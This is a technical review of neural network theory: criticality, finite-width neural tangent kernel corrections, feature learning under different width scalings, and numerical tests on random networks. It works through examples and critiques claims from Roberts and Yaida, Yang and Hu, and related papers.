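For a single input, the factor C_W⟨σ′²⟩ in the last term is the perpendicular susceptibility χ⊥, so each layer's contribution is multiplied by χ⊥ once for every layer above it. In a network of 100 layers with χ⊥ = 0.95, the first layer's contribution shrinks to about 0.6% of its original size, and with χ⊥ = 1.05 it grows about 125-fold. This is the vanishing and exploding gradient problem. When gradients vanish, the early layers receive almost no training signal, and when they explode, training becomes unstable.

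The parallel condition, χ∥ = 1, also matters in training because it keeps K from changing exponentially with depth. If K grew exponentially, so would the outputs and the errors that drive the updates. If it shrank exponentially, the weights of deep layers would stop changing, because a weight's gradient is proportional to its input activation. The two conditions that keep signals from exploding or vanishing in the forward pass therefore do the same for gradients in the backward pass.

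Roberts and Yaida call criticality a complete solution to the problem of exploding and vanishing gradients. They consider gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a threshold, unnecessary and possibly harmful in critical networks. These claims go further than their derivation, which covers only the typical gradient of a plain multilayer perceptron at initialization. Clipping also protects against rare large gradients later in training.

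Criticality removes exponential imbalances between layers, but imbalances that grow more slowly with depth can remain. In a critical ReLU network with equal learning rates, every layer contributes the same amount to the NTK, so the NTK grows in proportion to L. Dividing all the rates by L compensates for this growth. In a critical tanh network with equal rates, the biases of layer k contribute about λ_b k/L, so the later layers dominate. In a 50-layer network, the biases together contribute about 25λ_b, while the weights contribute only about 0.5λ_W. Dividing each layer's bias rate by its layer number restores the balance. Roberts and Yaida wonder whether this extra tuning partly explains why practitioners came to prefer ReLU to tanh, which is a reasonable guess, but they report no experiment on it.

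### Infinite width: regression on fixed functions

The infinite-width NTK is also constant in time. In this parametrization, a weight between two hidden layers has a typical size of 1/√n and moves by only about 1/n^(3/2) during training, and an output-layer weight moves by about 1/n. The moves are tiny relative to the weights, but there are so many of them that the output still changes by an amount of order one. This is the lazy regime. The parameters stay so close to their starting values θ₀ that the first term of the Taylor series is enough:

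f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_μ (θ_μ − θ₀_μ) ∂f₀(x)/∂θ_μ.

The derivatives on the right are functions of x that the random draw fixes once and for all. Training only adjusts the coefficients in front of them, as in ordinary linear regression. With squared error the result has a closed form, which Halverson derives by solving the training equation exactly:

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Σ_ab Θ(x, x_a) (Θ⁻¹)_ab (y_b − f₀(x_b)).

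Here Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix of NTK values on the training examples. The trained network reproduces every training label exactly, and for a new input it interpolates between the labels using coefficients determined by Θ. This is kernel regression. Halverson objects that it is not learning in the usual sense, because nothing that happens inside the network can change the interpolation rule.

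Roberts and Yaida show that one large training step, with a suitably modified gradient, produces the same trained function as many small steps.

After one training step in a network of width n, the mean and variance of the change in a last-hidden-layer preactivation both fall as 1/n. A single preactivation therefore changes by roughly 1/√n, in a direction that depends on the random weight above it, and does not change at all at infinite width.

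### At finite width the kernel varies between draws

The first layer's NTK has no random terms, so it is the same for every draw of the initial weights. The second layer's NTK averages over a finite number of neurons, so it varies between draws. Each deeper layer adds to this variation, as it does for the four-point vertex V. Roberts and Yaida find that, at criticality, the NTK's variance divided by its squared mean grows as L/n in both the scale-invariant class and the K* = 0 class.

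The coefficients are sizable. For a ten-layer ReLU network without biases, their calculation gives the NTK a relative variance of about 32/n for a single input. Its standard deviation across random initializations is therefore about 18% of its mean at a width of 1,000 and more than half its mean at a width of 100, where a first-order expansion is doubtful.

In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026) prove that the mean of H(x, x) has no finite-width correction for ReLU and other scale-invariant activation functions. They derive this with Feynman diagrams, which particle physicists use to organize long calculations. They also show that the critical initialization stabilizes the NTK's statistics at every order in 1/n, whereas Roberts and Yaida had worked out only the first order.

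The NTK could differ between random initializations and still stay constant while each network trains. We need the next term of the Taylor series to find out whether it changes during training.

### A quadratic model with two parameters

Roberts and Yaida introduce this term through a model simpler than a network. A linear model adds up fixed feature functions φ_j(x) with adjustable weights w_j. Their quadratic model has an additional term:

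f(x) = Σ_j w_j φ_j(x) + (ε/2) Σ_jk w_j w_k ψ_jk(x),

where ε is a small number and the ψ_jk are further fixed functions. The derivative of f with respect to w_j is what the model effectively uses as its jth feature:

φ_j(x) + ε Σ_k w_k ψ_jk(x).

This effective feature function is a fixed function plus a shift that depends on the parameters, so training changes the features when it changes the weights.

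A case with two parameters makes this concrete. Let φ₁ = 1, φ₂ = x and ψ₁₂ = ψ₂₁ = x², with the other ψ equal to zero, so that

f(x) = w₁ + w₂x + ε w₁w₂x².

The effective features are 1 + εw₂x² and x + εw₁x². Both weights start at zero, and we train the model on a single example, x = 2 with label 5. If ε = 0, gradient descent ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, so the model is the line 1 + 2x, which predicts 3 at x = 1.

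With ε = 0.1 and many small steps, the weights end at about 1.01 and 1.66. The features change from a constant and a straight line to 1 + 0.17x² and x + 0.10x². The prediction at x = 1 is 2.84, and the model's kernel at the training example rises from 5 to about 8.5.

The prediction now also depends on the path training takes. A single gradient step with a learning rate of about 0.175 fits the same example exactly, but it ends at weights of 0.88 and 1.75 and predicts 2.78. To first order in ε, the predictions are 3 − 1.6ε for small steps and 3 − 2.8ε for the single step, or 2.84 and 2.72. The first-order formula is off by 0.06 for the single step, more than for small steps, which shows how quickly it can lose accuracy when the features move this much.

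Training adds a multiple of x² to both features and can add nothing else, because the functions ψ_jk fix in advance which shapes are available. In a real network, the architecture and the random initialization determine the available shapes.

### The differential of the NTK in a deep network

For a network, the counterpart of εψ is the second derivative of the output with respect to pairs of parameters. The differential of the NTK (dNTK) combines it with two first derivatives:

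dH(x₀; x₁, x₂) = Σ_μν λ_μ λ_ν (∂²f(x₀)/∂θ_μ∂θ_ν)(∂f(x₁)/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x₂)/∂θ_ν).

One gradient step changes the NTK by

ΔH(x, x′) = −η Σ_a [dH(x; x′, x_a) + dH(x′; x, x_a)] (f(x_a) − y_a).

If the dNTK is zero, the NTK does not move at this order.

The second derivative of a preactivation with respect to the parameters is zero in the first layer, because a first-layer preactivation is linear in that layer's weights and biases. A second-layer preactivation contains products of first-layer and second-layer weights, so its second derivative is not zero. Each additional layer adds more such products.

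A deep linear network shows the growth in a formula short enough to check by hand. Take C_W = 1, no biases, and the same λ_W in every layer. The dNTK's own average over draws vanishes, because flipping the signs of all the last-layer weights flips its sign. The informative quantity is its average product with the output, for a single input and a single output neuron. Each pair of layers contributes in proportion to the distance between them, and dividing the total by Θ² gives, at leading order,

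E[f · dH] / Θ² = (L² − 1) / (3Ln).

This is 0 for one layer, 0.5/n for two, 3.3/n for ten and 16.7/n for fifty. For deep networks it approaches L/(3n). Roberts and Yaida find the same proportionality to L/n for nonlinear activation functions in the scale-invariant and K* = 0 classes, with different coefficients. In this theory, then, features change more as depth increases relative to width.

### The second differential and the nearly-kernel prediction

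The dNTK itself changes during training, at a rate given by the two second differentials of the NTK (ddNTKs). One contains a third derivative of the output, and the other contains a product of two second derivatives. Both have averages of order 1/n, so a consistent calculation at this order must include them.

A network with one hidden layer of n linear neurons and a single training example shows the effects of the dNTK and ddNTK. Let K be the variance of the network's output at initialization. The NTK is then about 2K, and the dNTK is 2Kf/n, where f is the current output. As many small training steps move the output from f₀ to the label y, the dNTK changes with f, and the NTK rises by (y² − f₀²)/n at leading order. If the dNTK stayed at its initial value, the NTK would instead change by 2f₀(y − f₀)/n, which averages to −2K/n over initializations, whatever the label. With the changing dNTK,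 the average is (y² − K)/n, so the average kernel depends on the label only through the ddNTK, which describes how the dNTK changes. For a label twice the typical size of the initial output, the NTK rises on average by 1.5% at a width of 100.

Roberts and Yaida call the resulting prediction rule a nearly-kernel method. A kernel method uses the inputs only through the kernel, which is a function of two inputs. A nearly-kernel method adds to kernel regression a correction built from the meta-kernel, a function of three inputs. The meta-kernel is εx₀²(x₁ + x₂) in the two-parameter example. In a network, the dNTK plays this role, and the ddNTKs add functions of four inputs.

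Unlike the kernel regression prediction, the corrected prediction depends on the training algorithm, as in the two-parameter example, and is not proportional to the labels. In kernel regression, doubling every label doubles the average prediction. At finite width, the ddNTKs contribute terms cubic in the labels, so the proportionality fails by an amount of order L/n.

These formulas are more useful for analysis than for computing predictions because they involve functions of three and four inputs. For 1,000 training images, the kernel has a million entries, but a function of three inputs has a billion and a function of four has a trillion. The formulas also expand around a fixed kernel, so they become unreliable when training changes the kernel by a large factor. Theories that start from a limit where hidden layers already learn are more suitable in that case.

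### The Bayesian version

Gradient descent changes a single network, while Bayesian inference keeps the whole ensemble of random networks, called the prior, and gives more weight to those whose outputs match the labels, producing a reweighted ensemble called the posterior. Roberts and Yaida also do this calculation and find the same division between infinite and finite width.

For one input and one output neuron, the output given the last hidden layer is Gaussian with variance Ĝ, which is C_b plus C_W times that layer's average squared activation. The probability of the label depends on the hidden layer only through Ĝ. At infinite width, Ĝ equals K in every draw, so the label is equally probable under every state of the hidden layer, and the layer's posterior equals its prior.

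At finite width Ĝ varies, and a label that is large compared with √K makes draws with a large Ĝ more probable. To leading order, the average of any function O of the last hidden layer shifts by

Cov(Ĝ, O) · (y² − K) / (2K²).

For a network with one hidden ReLU layer at criticality, the variance of Ĝ is 5K²/n. If the label is twice as large as a typical output, so y² = 4K, the average Ĝ rises by 7.5K/n, which is 7.5% of K at a width of 100 and 0.75% at a width of 1,000.

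Roberts and Yaida write in a footnote, leaving the proof as an exercise, that the shift one layer further down is only of order 1/n², but a linear network with two hidden layers is a counterexample. Its output variance Ĝ is the mean square of the second hidden layer, which on average equals the mean square of the first. The covariance between Ĝ and the square of one first-layer neuron is therefore 2K²/n, and the formula above gives a shift of (y² − K)/n for that neuron. The shift in the second hidden layer is 2(y² − K)/n, which is twice as large but of the same order in 1/n. Correcting this error does not affect their main conclusion, and it makes the Bayesian result more similar to gradient descent, in which all the hidden layers move.

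### The optimal aspect ratio

If L/n sets both how much a network's features can change and how much the network varies between random initializations, an intermediate value may be best. The book's appendix on information theory derives such a value using the mutual information between two groups of neurons in the last layer, which measures how much knowing the values of one group reduces our uncertainty about the other.

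It is zero at infinite width, where the neurons are independent, and positive at finite width, where they share the random variance Ĝ. Let v be the variance of Ĝ divided by K². For a deep critical network v is about νL/n, where ν is 5 for ReLU, 2 for a linear network and 2/3 for tanh. Split the n_L output neurons into groups of m₁ and m₂. Expanding the entropy of the nearly Gaussian distribution gives

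I = (m₁m₂/8) [v² − (20 + 3n_L) v³/6 + …].

The first term grows with depth and the second reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 4/(20 + 3n_L), or

L/n = 4 / [(20 + 3n_L) ν].

With ten output neurons, the optimal depth-to-width ratio is 0.016 for ReLU, 0.04 for a linear network and 0.12 for tanh. At a width of 1,000, these ratios correspond to 16, 40 and 120 layers.

The derivation assumes a plain perceptron at criticality, with equal hidden widths and a single input. It also assumes that the best architecture is the one whose untrained output neurons share the most information. This criterion does not involve the data or the task, and the derivation does not connect it to accuracy after training.

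The maximum is also questionable. At the optimal ratio, the cubic term cancels two thirds of the quadratic term, so there is no good reason to neglect later terms. For neurons that share a random variance, the exact mutual information grows without limit as that variance spreads over more orders of magnitude, while the truncated formula eventually becomes negative. The maximum probably results from stopping at third order. The formula also gives implausible results for networks with many outputs. For an image classifier with 1,000 categories, ReLU neurons and a width of 1,000, it gives an optimal depth of about a quarter of a layer. The appendix supports the weaker claim that suitable depths scale in proportion to width, with a coefficient that depends on the activation function, but its specific numbers are much less reliable.

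### What "representation learning" means in the theory

Roberts and Yaida say that a network learns representations if training changes the probability distribution of its hidden-layer preactivations. In Bayesian inference, this means a hidden layer's posterior differs from its prior. In gradient descent, it means the update to the hidden preactivations has a nonzero mean or covariance. A change in the NTK during training is the corresponding test for the derivatives of the output. By each of these tests, the change vanishes at infinite width, and at finite width its leading size scales as 1/n and grows with depth.

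The definition of representation learning does not depend on what the representation encodes. In the network with one linear hidden layer and one training example, the average squared activation rises by 1.5% at a width of 100 when the label is twice the typical output. This counts as representation learning, although the network's internal response to one input has only become slightly stronger.

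A network can also acquire a feature in the interpretability sense without learning a representation by Roberts and Yaida's definition. If an infinitely wide network learned to detect whiskers by reweighting its fixed random functions, it would have a whisker feature, but its hidden layers would have the same distribution as before training.

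## Theories in which feature learning is not a small correction

In Roberts and Yaida's theory, the change in the hidden layers during training shrinks to zero as the width grows. This is partly because of how they scale weights and learning rates with width. If the output weights start smaller and the hidden weights learn faster, the hidden layers change substantially even in an infinitely wide network.

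### How the size of the output weights decides

Take a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a single number x as its input:

f(x) = Σ_j v_j σ(z_j), with z_j = u_j x.

The hidden weights u_j have a typical size of 1. One gradient step on the example x = 1 with label y changes each hidden preactivation by

Δz_j = −η_u (f − y) v_j σ′(z_j),

where η_u is the learning rate of the hidden weights. Through this change alone, the output moves by about

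Δf = −η_u (f − y) Σ_j v_j² σ′(z_j)².

Training is useful only if it changes the output by an amount of order one at every width. This requirement and the size of the output weights v_j determine η_u, which determines how far each neuron moves.

In NTK scaling, which Roberts and Yaida use, v_j is about 1/√n. The sum has n terms of size 1/n, so it is of order one and η_u can stay fixed as n grows. Each preactivation moves by about 1/√n, which is 1% of its typical size at a width of 10,000. In mean-field scaling, v_j is about 1/n, so the sum is about 1/n and η_u has to grow in proportion to n. Each preactivation then moves by about n × 1/n, which is of order one at any width.

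Each output weight changes by about 1/n per step, whether its initial size is about 1/√n or, as in mean-field scaling, about 1/n. The change is negligible relative to the weight in the first case but as large as the weight itself in the second.

The name "mean-field" comes from the output, which is now an average over neurons. At initialization the terms of this average have random signs and nearly cancel, so the output starts at about 1/√n. After a training step, the changes to different neurons all push the output in the same direction, so they do not cancel. Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen, among others, studied this limit for networks with one hidden layer in 2018.

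### Feature learning or a fixed kernel, but not both

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, extend the comparison to deep networks. They give each layer exponents that specify how its weights and learning rate depend on n. They discard choices that make signals blow up as n grows or that keep the output from changing during training. For the rest, they calculate a number r such that the activations of the last hidden layer change by about n^(−r) during training.

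At infinite width, training changes the hidden representation if r = 0 and reduces to gradient descent with a fixed kernel if r > 0. NTK scaling has r = 1/2. Yang and Hu prove that every remaining choice falls into exactly one of these two groups, assuming that the activation function is tanh or a smooth approximation of ReLU and that the number of training steps does not grow with n. The proof assumes almost nothing about the data.

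PyTorch's default settings belong to the fixed-kernel group. Hidden and output weights start at about 1/√n, and all layers share one learning rate. A single step changes the output by an amount proportional to n times the learning rate, so the rate has to fall as 1/n to keep that change bounded. With this scaling, the movement of the features shrinks to zero as n grows. Networks of ordinary width with these settings do still learn features.

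Yang and Hu make two changes to the default parametrization. They divide the output by √n, which lets the middle layers learn at a rate that does not depend on width. The first layer would still move by only 1/n, because its input has a fixed number of components instead of n, so they also multiply its gradient by n. In the resulting maximal update parametrization, every layer's update changes the signal by order one, and they prove that no other stable scaling has this property. With one hidden layer, this parametrization is equivalent to mean-field scaling.

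Two predictions of the feature-learning limit differ sharply from the 2021 theory. In the fixed-kernel limit, pretraining a network and then fitting a new output layer works no better than starting from random weights, but in the feature-learning limit it can help. The output in the feature-learning limit also starts at exactly zero, and every random draw of the initial weights leads to the same trained function. The covariances and four-point correlations of the output, which Roberts and Yaida track from layer to layer, therefore vanish at infinite width.

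Like Roberts and Yaida, Yang and Hu define feature learning by how much the activations change, not by what they represent. Their experiment with Word2Vec, an early method for learning a vector for each word, is closer to the interpretability sense of "feature". The feature-learning limit did better on word analogies than both the NTK limit and finite-width networks. In a two-dimensional projection of its word vectors, US cities separated from US states, while the NTK vectors looked essentially random. This is good evidence that the fixed-kernel limit misses something that matters for language, but it comes from a linear network with one hidden layer. Yang and Hu could calculate the infinite-width limit exactly because such a network is equivalent to a finite one whose width is the number of input components plus the number of outputs.

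The width exponents also suggest how to adjust settings tuned on a small network for a larger one. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) bases its framework on these exponents and covers Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent.

### Yaida's family of scalings

Yang and Hu call the absence of feature learning a "fatal weakness" of NTK theory as a model of practical networks. Yaida (2022) replies in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies* that this conclusion depends on holding depth fixed while width grows.

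He derives the possible scalings by requiring that hidden preactivations stay of order one at every width, that every layer contribute equally to the NTK up to constant factors, and that a training step move the output by order one. The first requirement does not constrain the output layer, which leaves one free number, s. Compared with NTK scaling, the variance of the output weights shrinks by a factor of n^s, so their typical size is n^(−(1+s)/2), and the learning rate of the hidden weights grows by a factor of n^s. NTK scaling is s = 0 and maximal update is s = 1. If s were below 0, the initial outputs would grow with width, and if it were above 1, the changes in the NTK would grow with width.

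The calculation for one hidden layer works for any s, and each preactivation moves by about n^(−(1−s)/2) per step. For deep networks, Yaida finds that the leading change in the NTK during training is proportional to

γ = L / n^(1−s).

At s = 0, γ is L/n. For any s below 1, γ stays constant if the depth grows as n^(1−s), and the network keeps learning features however large it becomes. At s = 1/2, for example, a network four times as wide should be twice as deep.

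A linear network with one hidden layer shows the whole family in a single formula. Let H be the NTK at the training input x = 1, including all the learning-rate factors, so that H starts at about 2 for every s. During training with many small steps, the quantity H² − 4f²/n^(1−s) stays constant. If the output starts at 0 and ends at the label y, the kernel therefore grows by a factor of

√(1 + y²/n^(1−s)).

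For y = 2, the growth is as follows.

| Width | s = 0 (NTK scaling) | s = 1/2 | s = 1 (maximal update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 18% | 124% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 124% |

(The similar example in the previous section gave 1.5% for s = 0 at a width of 100 because it averaged over initial outputs instead of starting at 0.)

Yaida's family also separates two effects that the 2021 theory ties together. At s = 0, the change of the kernel during training and its variation between random draws are both of order L/n, so a network can only learn more features if its kernel also varies more between draws. For s > 0, the variation is still of order L/n, but the change during training is of order L/n^(1−s). A network with 10 layers, a width of 10,000 and s = 1/2 has γ = 0.1 but L/n = 0.001. At s = 0, reaching γ = 0.1 at that width would take 1,000 layers. If n and L grow together at fixed γ,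 with s strictly between 0 and 1, the kernel still changes during training even though its variation between draws goes to zero.

Yaida derives these scalings for plain perceptrons with smooth activation functions. For networks with one hidden layer, he shows that higher powers of γ suppress the higher-order terms. Extending this result to deep networks is a plausible extrapolation. He added a note that Yang and Hu's appendix already contained the same one-parameter family, so his new contribution is the role of depth. The analysis does not determine which value of s is best for training, and he wrote in 2022 that neither theory nor experiment had settled the question.

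### Expanding around the feature-learning limit

At s = 1, γ equals L, which is never small. One can still expand in the inverse width by starting from the feature-learning limit instead of a fixed kernel. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan described the changing kernels of this limit with self-consistent equations in 2022, and they developed such an expansion in 2023.

In the linear example with s = 1 and y = 2, the kernel grows from 2 to 4.47 at infinite width. At width 100, the initial kernel varies between random draws by about 10%, but the final kernel varies by only about 2%, because training adds the same large amount in every draw. An expansion around the feature-learning limit includes the growth from 2 to 4.47 in full and treats only the differences between draws as corrections. It assumes that the dataset, depth and training time stay fixed as the width grows.

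The approach is harder to use because its starting point is more complicated. At infinite width, the 2021 theory has a closed-form answer in terms of one fixed kernel, but the feature-learning limit of a nonlinear network usually requires numerically solving equations that couple the kernels at all training steps.

### Many training examples and the role of criticality

Hidden layers can also change substantially in NTK scaling if the number of training examples, P, grows with the width. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (Fischer, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) shows this for Bayesian training.

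For a single input, the output of a random network is Gaussian with a random variance Ĝ, as in the Bayesian calculation of the previous section. For P inputs, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with a random P × P covariance matrix C. The prior over functions is therefore exactly a mixture of Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The variance of each entry of C is of order 1/n.

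Training gives more weight to the matrices C under which the labels are probable. The logarithm of that probability is of order P, while the logarithm of the prior probability of C is of order n. When n is much larger than P, the prior dominates and C stays at the infinite-width kernel K. When P and n are comparable, both terms affect C, which remains different from K however large P and n become. The small parameter is therefore P/n, and the theory makes no specific assumptions about the distribution of inputs and labels.

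The compromise satisfies two sets of equations that have to hold together. One runs forward through the layers like the kernel recursion. The other runs backward and carries an error signal, which starts at the output as

E = ½ C⁻¹ (YYᵀ − C) C⁻¹

when the labels have no noise. Here Y is the list of labels, so with labels of +1 and −1 the matrix YYᵀ has an entry of +1 for two examples of the same class and −1 for two of different classes. The error signal vanishes when C equals YYᵀ. For a single example it reduces to (y² − K)/(2K²), the factor in Roberts and Yaida's Bayesian result.

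At first order in 1/n, the forward equations add a term to each layer's kernel. This term is proportional to the error signal times the kernel's variance across random initializations, so kernels that vary more adapt more. Every hidden layer's kernel shifts at order 1/n, as in the linear network with two hidden layers from the previous section.

As the error signal travels back through the network, each layer multiplies its component for a pair of different inputs by C_W⟨σ′(z)σ′(z′)⟩, which equals χ⊥ when the inputs are nearly identical. The signal therefore reaches the early layers best near the critical point. But it starts out largest when the weight variance is small, because a small output kernel is far from YYᵀ. The product of these two effects peaks at a weight variance well below the critical one.

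Fischer and colleagues tested this on networks with 20 hidden layers of width 500, trained on 12 examples of a noisy version of XOR, a simple classification problem that no linear model can solve. They used an S-shaped activation function similar to tanh, for which the critical weight variance was about 1.38. As they lowered the variance, the trained kernels became more similar to YYᵀ until about the predicted peak, below which the similarity dropped abruptly because gradients vanished. In the 2021 theory, criticality is the condition for a deep network to train well, but this result suggests that feature learning can be strongest somewhat to one side of it.

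The theory also matched trained networks with three hidden layers on XOR, and networks with two hidden layers of width 2,000 that distinguished handwritten zeros from threes. The similarity measure ignores the overall size of the kernel, so the kernels had changed in structure and not only in size. The match was worse for narrow networks and for larger numbers of examples, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to their method of solution. The full equations are exact when P and n grow together, but for nonlinear networks the group solved only a version that is linear in the error signal and valid for P/n much less than 1. With 12 examples and 500 neurons, P/n is 0.024. Their experiments therefore do not yet test the theory where feature learning is large.

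They also divided the variance of the output weights by a constant factor. At leading order, the correction in the early layers is proportional to this factor, and adaptation increased in every hidden layer of the networks they examined. Yaida's s has the same effect through a factor that grows with the width.

### Renormalization over the modes of the data

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, apply the renormalization group to a trained network's errors instead of to its layers. They start from the eigenfunctions of the infinite-width kernel, which are features in the theory's sense. Any function of the input is a sum of these eigenfunctions, or modes, and the kernel assigns each mode k an eigenvalue λ_k. After Bayesian training on P examples with noise level T, the infinite-width network reproduces on average a fraction

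λ_k / (λ_k + T/P)

of the target's component along mode k. Modes with eigenvalues well above T/P are learned and modes well below it are not.

The central assumption is that the eigenvalues fall as k^(−1−α) and the squares of the target's components fall as k^(−1−β), which is roughly what researchers find for many real datasets. The number of learnable modes is then about (P/T)^(1/(1+α)). For α = 0.2, ten times as much data makes about seven times as many modes learnable.

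A coarse-graining step averages over the modes with the smallest eigenvalues, then rescales the index k so that the remaining modes fill the original range. Peraza Coppola and colleagues use this step to track how the strength U of a small term that makes the output distribution non-Gaussian changes. The term can come from finite width or from a loss function other than squared error. In ordinary physical systems, a coupling like U grows or shrinks by a definite power of the rescaling factor. Here the power depends on which contribution one calculates and can lie anywhere between 2β − 1 and 2β, which they call a scaling interval.

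When the whole interval is positive, U grows as one averages over more modes, which makes it relevant in the sense of the magnet example. More data leaves fewer unlearned modes to average over, so U grows less. The paper concludes that networks with different values of U behave more and more like the same Gaussian process as P increases. In its simulations β is 0.3, so the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6, which is not enough to settle whether U matters less with more data. An explicit calculation of the average training loss shows that it does. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the largest term of the Gaussian-process loss falls as P^(−0.17) and the largest correction from U falls as P^(−0.33), so the relative correction shrinks, but only by a factor of about 1.5 for every tenfold increase in data.

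The 2021 theory, which does not assume a power law for the data, makes no comparable prediction of how the loss depends on P. The renormalization equations also suggest how to compensate for having less data. Peraza Coppola and colleagues simulated their model with 1,000 examples and with 500. With the original settings, the error was larger with 500 examples. When they changed T and U according to the equations, the error with 500 examples matched that of the larger system on the modes the two systems shared.

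They chose α, β and U by hand in these simulations, so the agreement supports the renormalization calculation but does not show that finite width produces a term of this form in a real deep network. The approach also assumes that U is small, so feature learning is still a small correction to a Gaussian process. The conclusion about large P holds only if U does not grow with the dataset. This may not be true at finite width, since Fischer and colleagues found that hidden kernels adapt more when P increases at a fixed width.

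### Where perturbation theory still holds

Scaling exponents describe a sequence of ever wider networks, so they can't be determined from the single network a practitioner trains. In one network of width 1,000, small output weights could equally well reflect s = 1 or an unusually small C_W at s = 0. Whether perturbation theory works for that network depends on how far its kernel moves during training.

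In the linear example, the kernel grows by √(1 + q) with q = y²/n^(1−s). Perturbation theory expands this as

1 + q/2 − q²/8 + q³/16 − …

The first-order formula, 1 + q/2, is accurate to within 1% for q up to about 0.3. In NTK scaling with y = 2, this covers every width above about 13. At s = 1 and y = 2, q equals 4 at every width. The partial sums of the series are then 1, 3, 1, 5 and −5, while the true factor is 2.24, so adding terms or neurons would not help. But with a label of 0.5, q is 0.25 even at s = 1, and the first-order formula gives 1.125, close to the true value of 1.118. Perturbation theory can therefore describe a network with maximal update scaling if the labels are small.

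Yaida's general condition is that γ is small, which holds for any s below 1 if the network is wide enough for its depth. Yang and Hu note that higher-order extensions of kernel training, such as the nearly-kernel method, cannot be infinite-width limits at a fixed depth. This is compatible with Yaida's position, because at a fixed depth and s = 0 the higher-order corrections vanish as the width n grows. These corrections describe networks of finite width, or networks whose depth grows with their width.

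A small γ is not enough when the dataset is large. Roberts and Yaida's corrections contain sums over the training examples, so a small L/n guarantees a small correction only for a dataset of fixed size. The handwritten digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Training a network of width 2,000 on all of them would give P/n = 30, far outside the range in which Fischer and colleagues could solve their equations for nonlinear networks.

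## Tests on simulated random networks

Roberts and Yaida left numerical checks out of their book on the grounds that readers can easily repeat them.

The simplest predictions are easy to test. An untrained network needs no data, so it is enough to draw random weights, pass an input through and average over many draws. Corrections of order 1/n are harder to measure because they are small compared with the differences between draws. If single networks scatter by 30% around their average, measuring a 1% correction to within a tenth of its size takes about 90,000 networks. Computing the predictions is also laborious. The first-order recursions give the 1/n corrections in each layer from the quantities in the layer before. With several inputs, they contain Gaussian integrals over up to four variables, which have no closed form for most activation functions. Guillen and colleagues believe they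 were the first to implement the first-order recursions for several inputs, years after the book appeared.

### Averages over many networks

They first tested how the NTK grows with depth by drawing 1,000 ReLU networks with 200 neurons per layer, no biases and up to 30 layers, and averaging the NTK at each layer. At C_W = 2 the theory predicts that the NTK for a single input x grows linearly with depth, as (x·x/n₀)ℓ, and the simulated average followed this line. The average grew exponentially when C_W was above 2 and decayed exponentially when it was below 2.

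To leading order, the NTK variance of a ReLU network is 32/n at ten layers and about 105/n at 30 layers. At width n = 200, the standard deviation for the 30-layer network is therefore about 70% of the mean, and an average over 1,000 networks is still uncertain by about 2%. This is precise enough to distinguish linear from exponential growth, but not to detect a small finite-width correction.

To look for corrections, Guillen and colleagues sampled 5 million four-layer networks at each of several widths. For a single input, the average NTK of ReLU networks matched the infinite-width value at every width, consistent with their proof. By the same variance formula, a sample of this size determines the average to within about 0.01% at a width of 100. For two different inputs, the average differed from the infinite-width value but approached it as the width grew.

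The covariance of a neuron's preactivations on two inputs is a simpler quantity that illustrates the size of such deviations. For two orthogonal inputs of equal length and a critical ReLU network without biases, a third-layer neuron's preactivations have a correlation of 0.49 at infinite width. At finite width n, their average covariance is smaller than at infinite width by a fraction of about 0.58/n, which is 3% at n = 20 and 0.3% at n = 200.

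They also solved the first-order recursions for four-layer GELU networks and compared the results with simulations at widths up to 220. Above a width of about 20, the corrected kernels agreed closely with the simulated averages, while the infinite-width kernels were visibly off. One correction term was therefore enough even at L/n = 0.2, a far larger ratio than one would expect a first-order theory to work for. But these networks were shallow, and the theory's distinctive claim is about depth. The evidence for that claim comes from the ReLU simulations, in which the four-point vertex V and the NTK's covariances followed powers of the layer number at C_W = 2, grew exponentially above it and decayed exponentially below it.

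### The average network and the typical network

All these checks compare averages over many random networks, but a practitioner trains only one. In a deep network, the signal can be far from the average because each layer multiplies it by a random factor. If that factor is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average signal over networks is the same at every depth. But in most networks the signal shrinks by about 1% every two layers, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and a few networks with much larger signals keep the average constant.

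In ReLU networks at C_W = 2, the average variance K stays constant from layer to layer at any width n, but the typical squared signal shrinks by a factor of about e^(−2.5/n) per layer. It is about 70% of the average in the last layer of the 30-layer networks of width 200, and about 2% after 100 layers of width 64.

Caesar works out the same effect for the distance between two nearby inputs, which determines the edge of chaos. The logarithm of the squared distance follows a random walk with one step per layer. For tanh networks of width n on the infinite-width edge of chaos with C_b = 0.05, the average step is −1.68/n and the variance of the walk grows by about 4/n per layer. A typical network of width 64 therefore shrinks squared distances by a factor of 14 over 100 layers, whereas in infinite-width theory they stay constant. Offsetting this shrinkage requires a larger weight variance, which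 causes the 8/n shift.

Each layer's preactivations are exactly Gaussian given the previous layer, so the simulations sample them directly, without weight matrices. Caesar located the value of C_W at which the measured drift changes sign. For widths of 256 and above, this value agreed with the formula within statistical error. At width 64, the measured shift was 0.14 and the predicted shift was 0.12. The formula failed at width 16 with small signals, where the measured drift was −0.64/n and the predicted drift was −1.02/n.

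A separate test used explicit weight matrices to track gradients backward through 400-layer networks. At a width of 64 on the infinite-width edge of chaos, the median squared gradient 96 layers below the output was 0.08 times its value at the output. The mean was 1.6 times that value, so the average alone would suggest that gradients grow slightly, although they shrink substantially in most networks. On the shifted edge, the median was 0.83 times the output value.

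This distinction also reconciles earlier calculations of averages, which showed no shift of the critical point at order 1/n, with simulations of single networks, which showed the transition at a larger C_W. According to Caesar, both results were correct for the quantities they described. At a fixed depth, a factor of e^(cL/n) is just 1 + cL/n, which looks like an ordinary correction. It looks like a shifted critical point only when the depth is comparable to the width, where Roberts and Yaida's expansion no longer applies.

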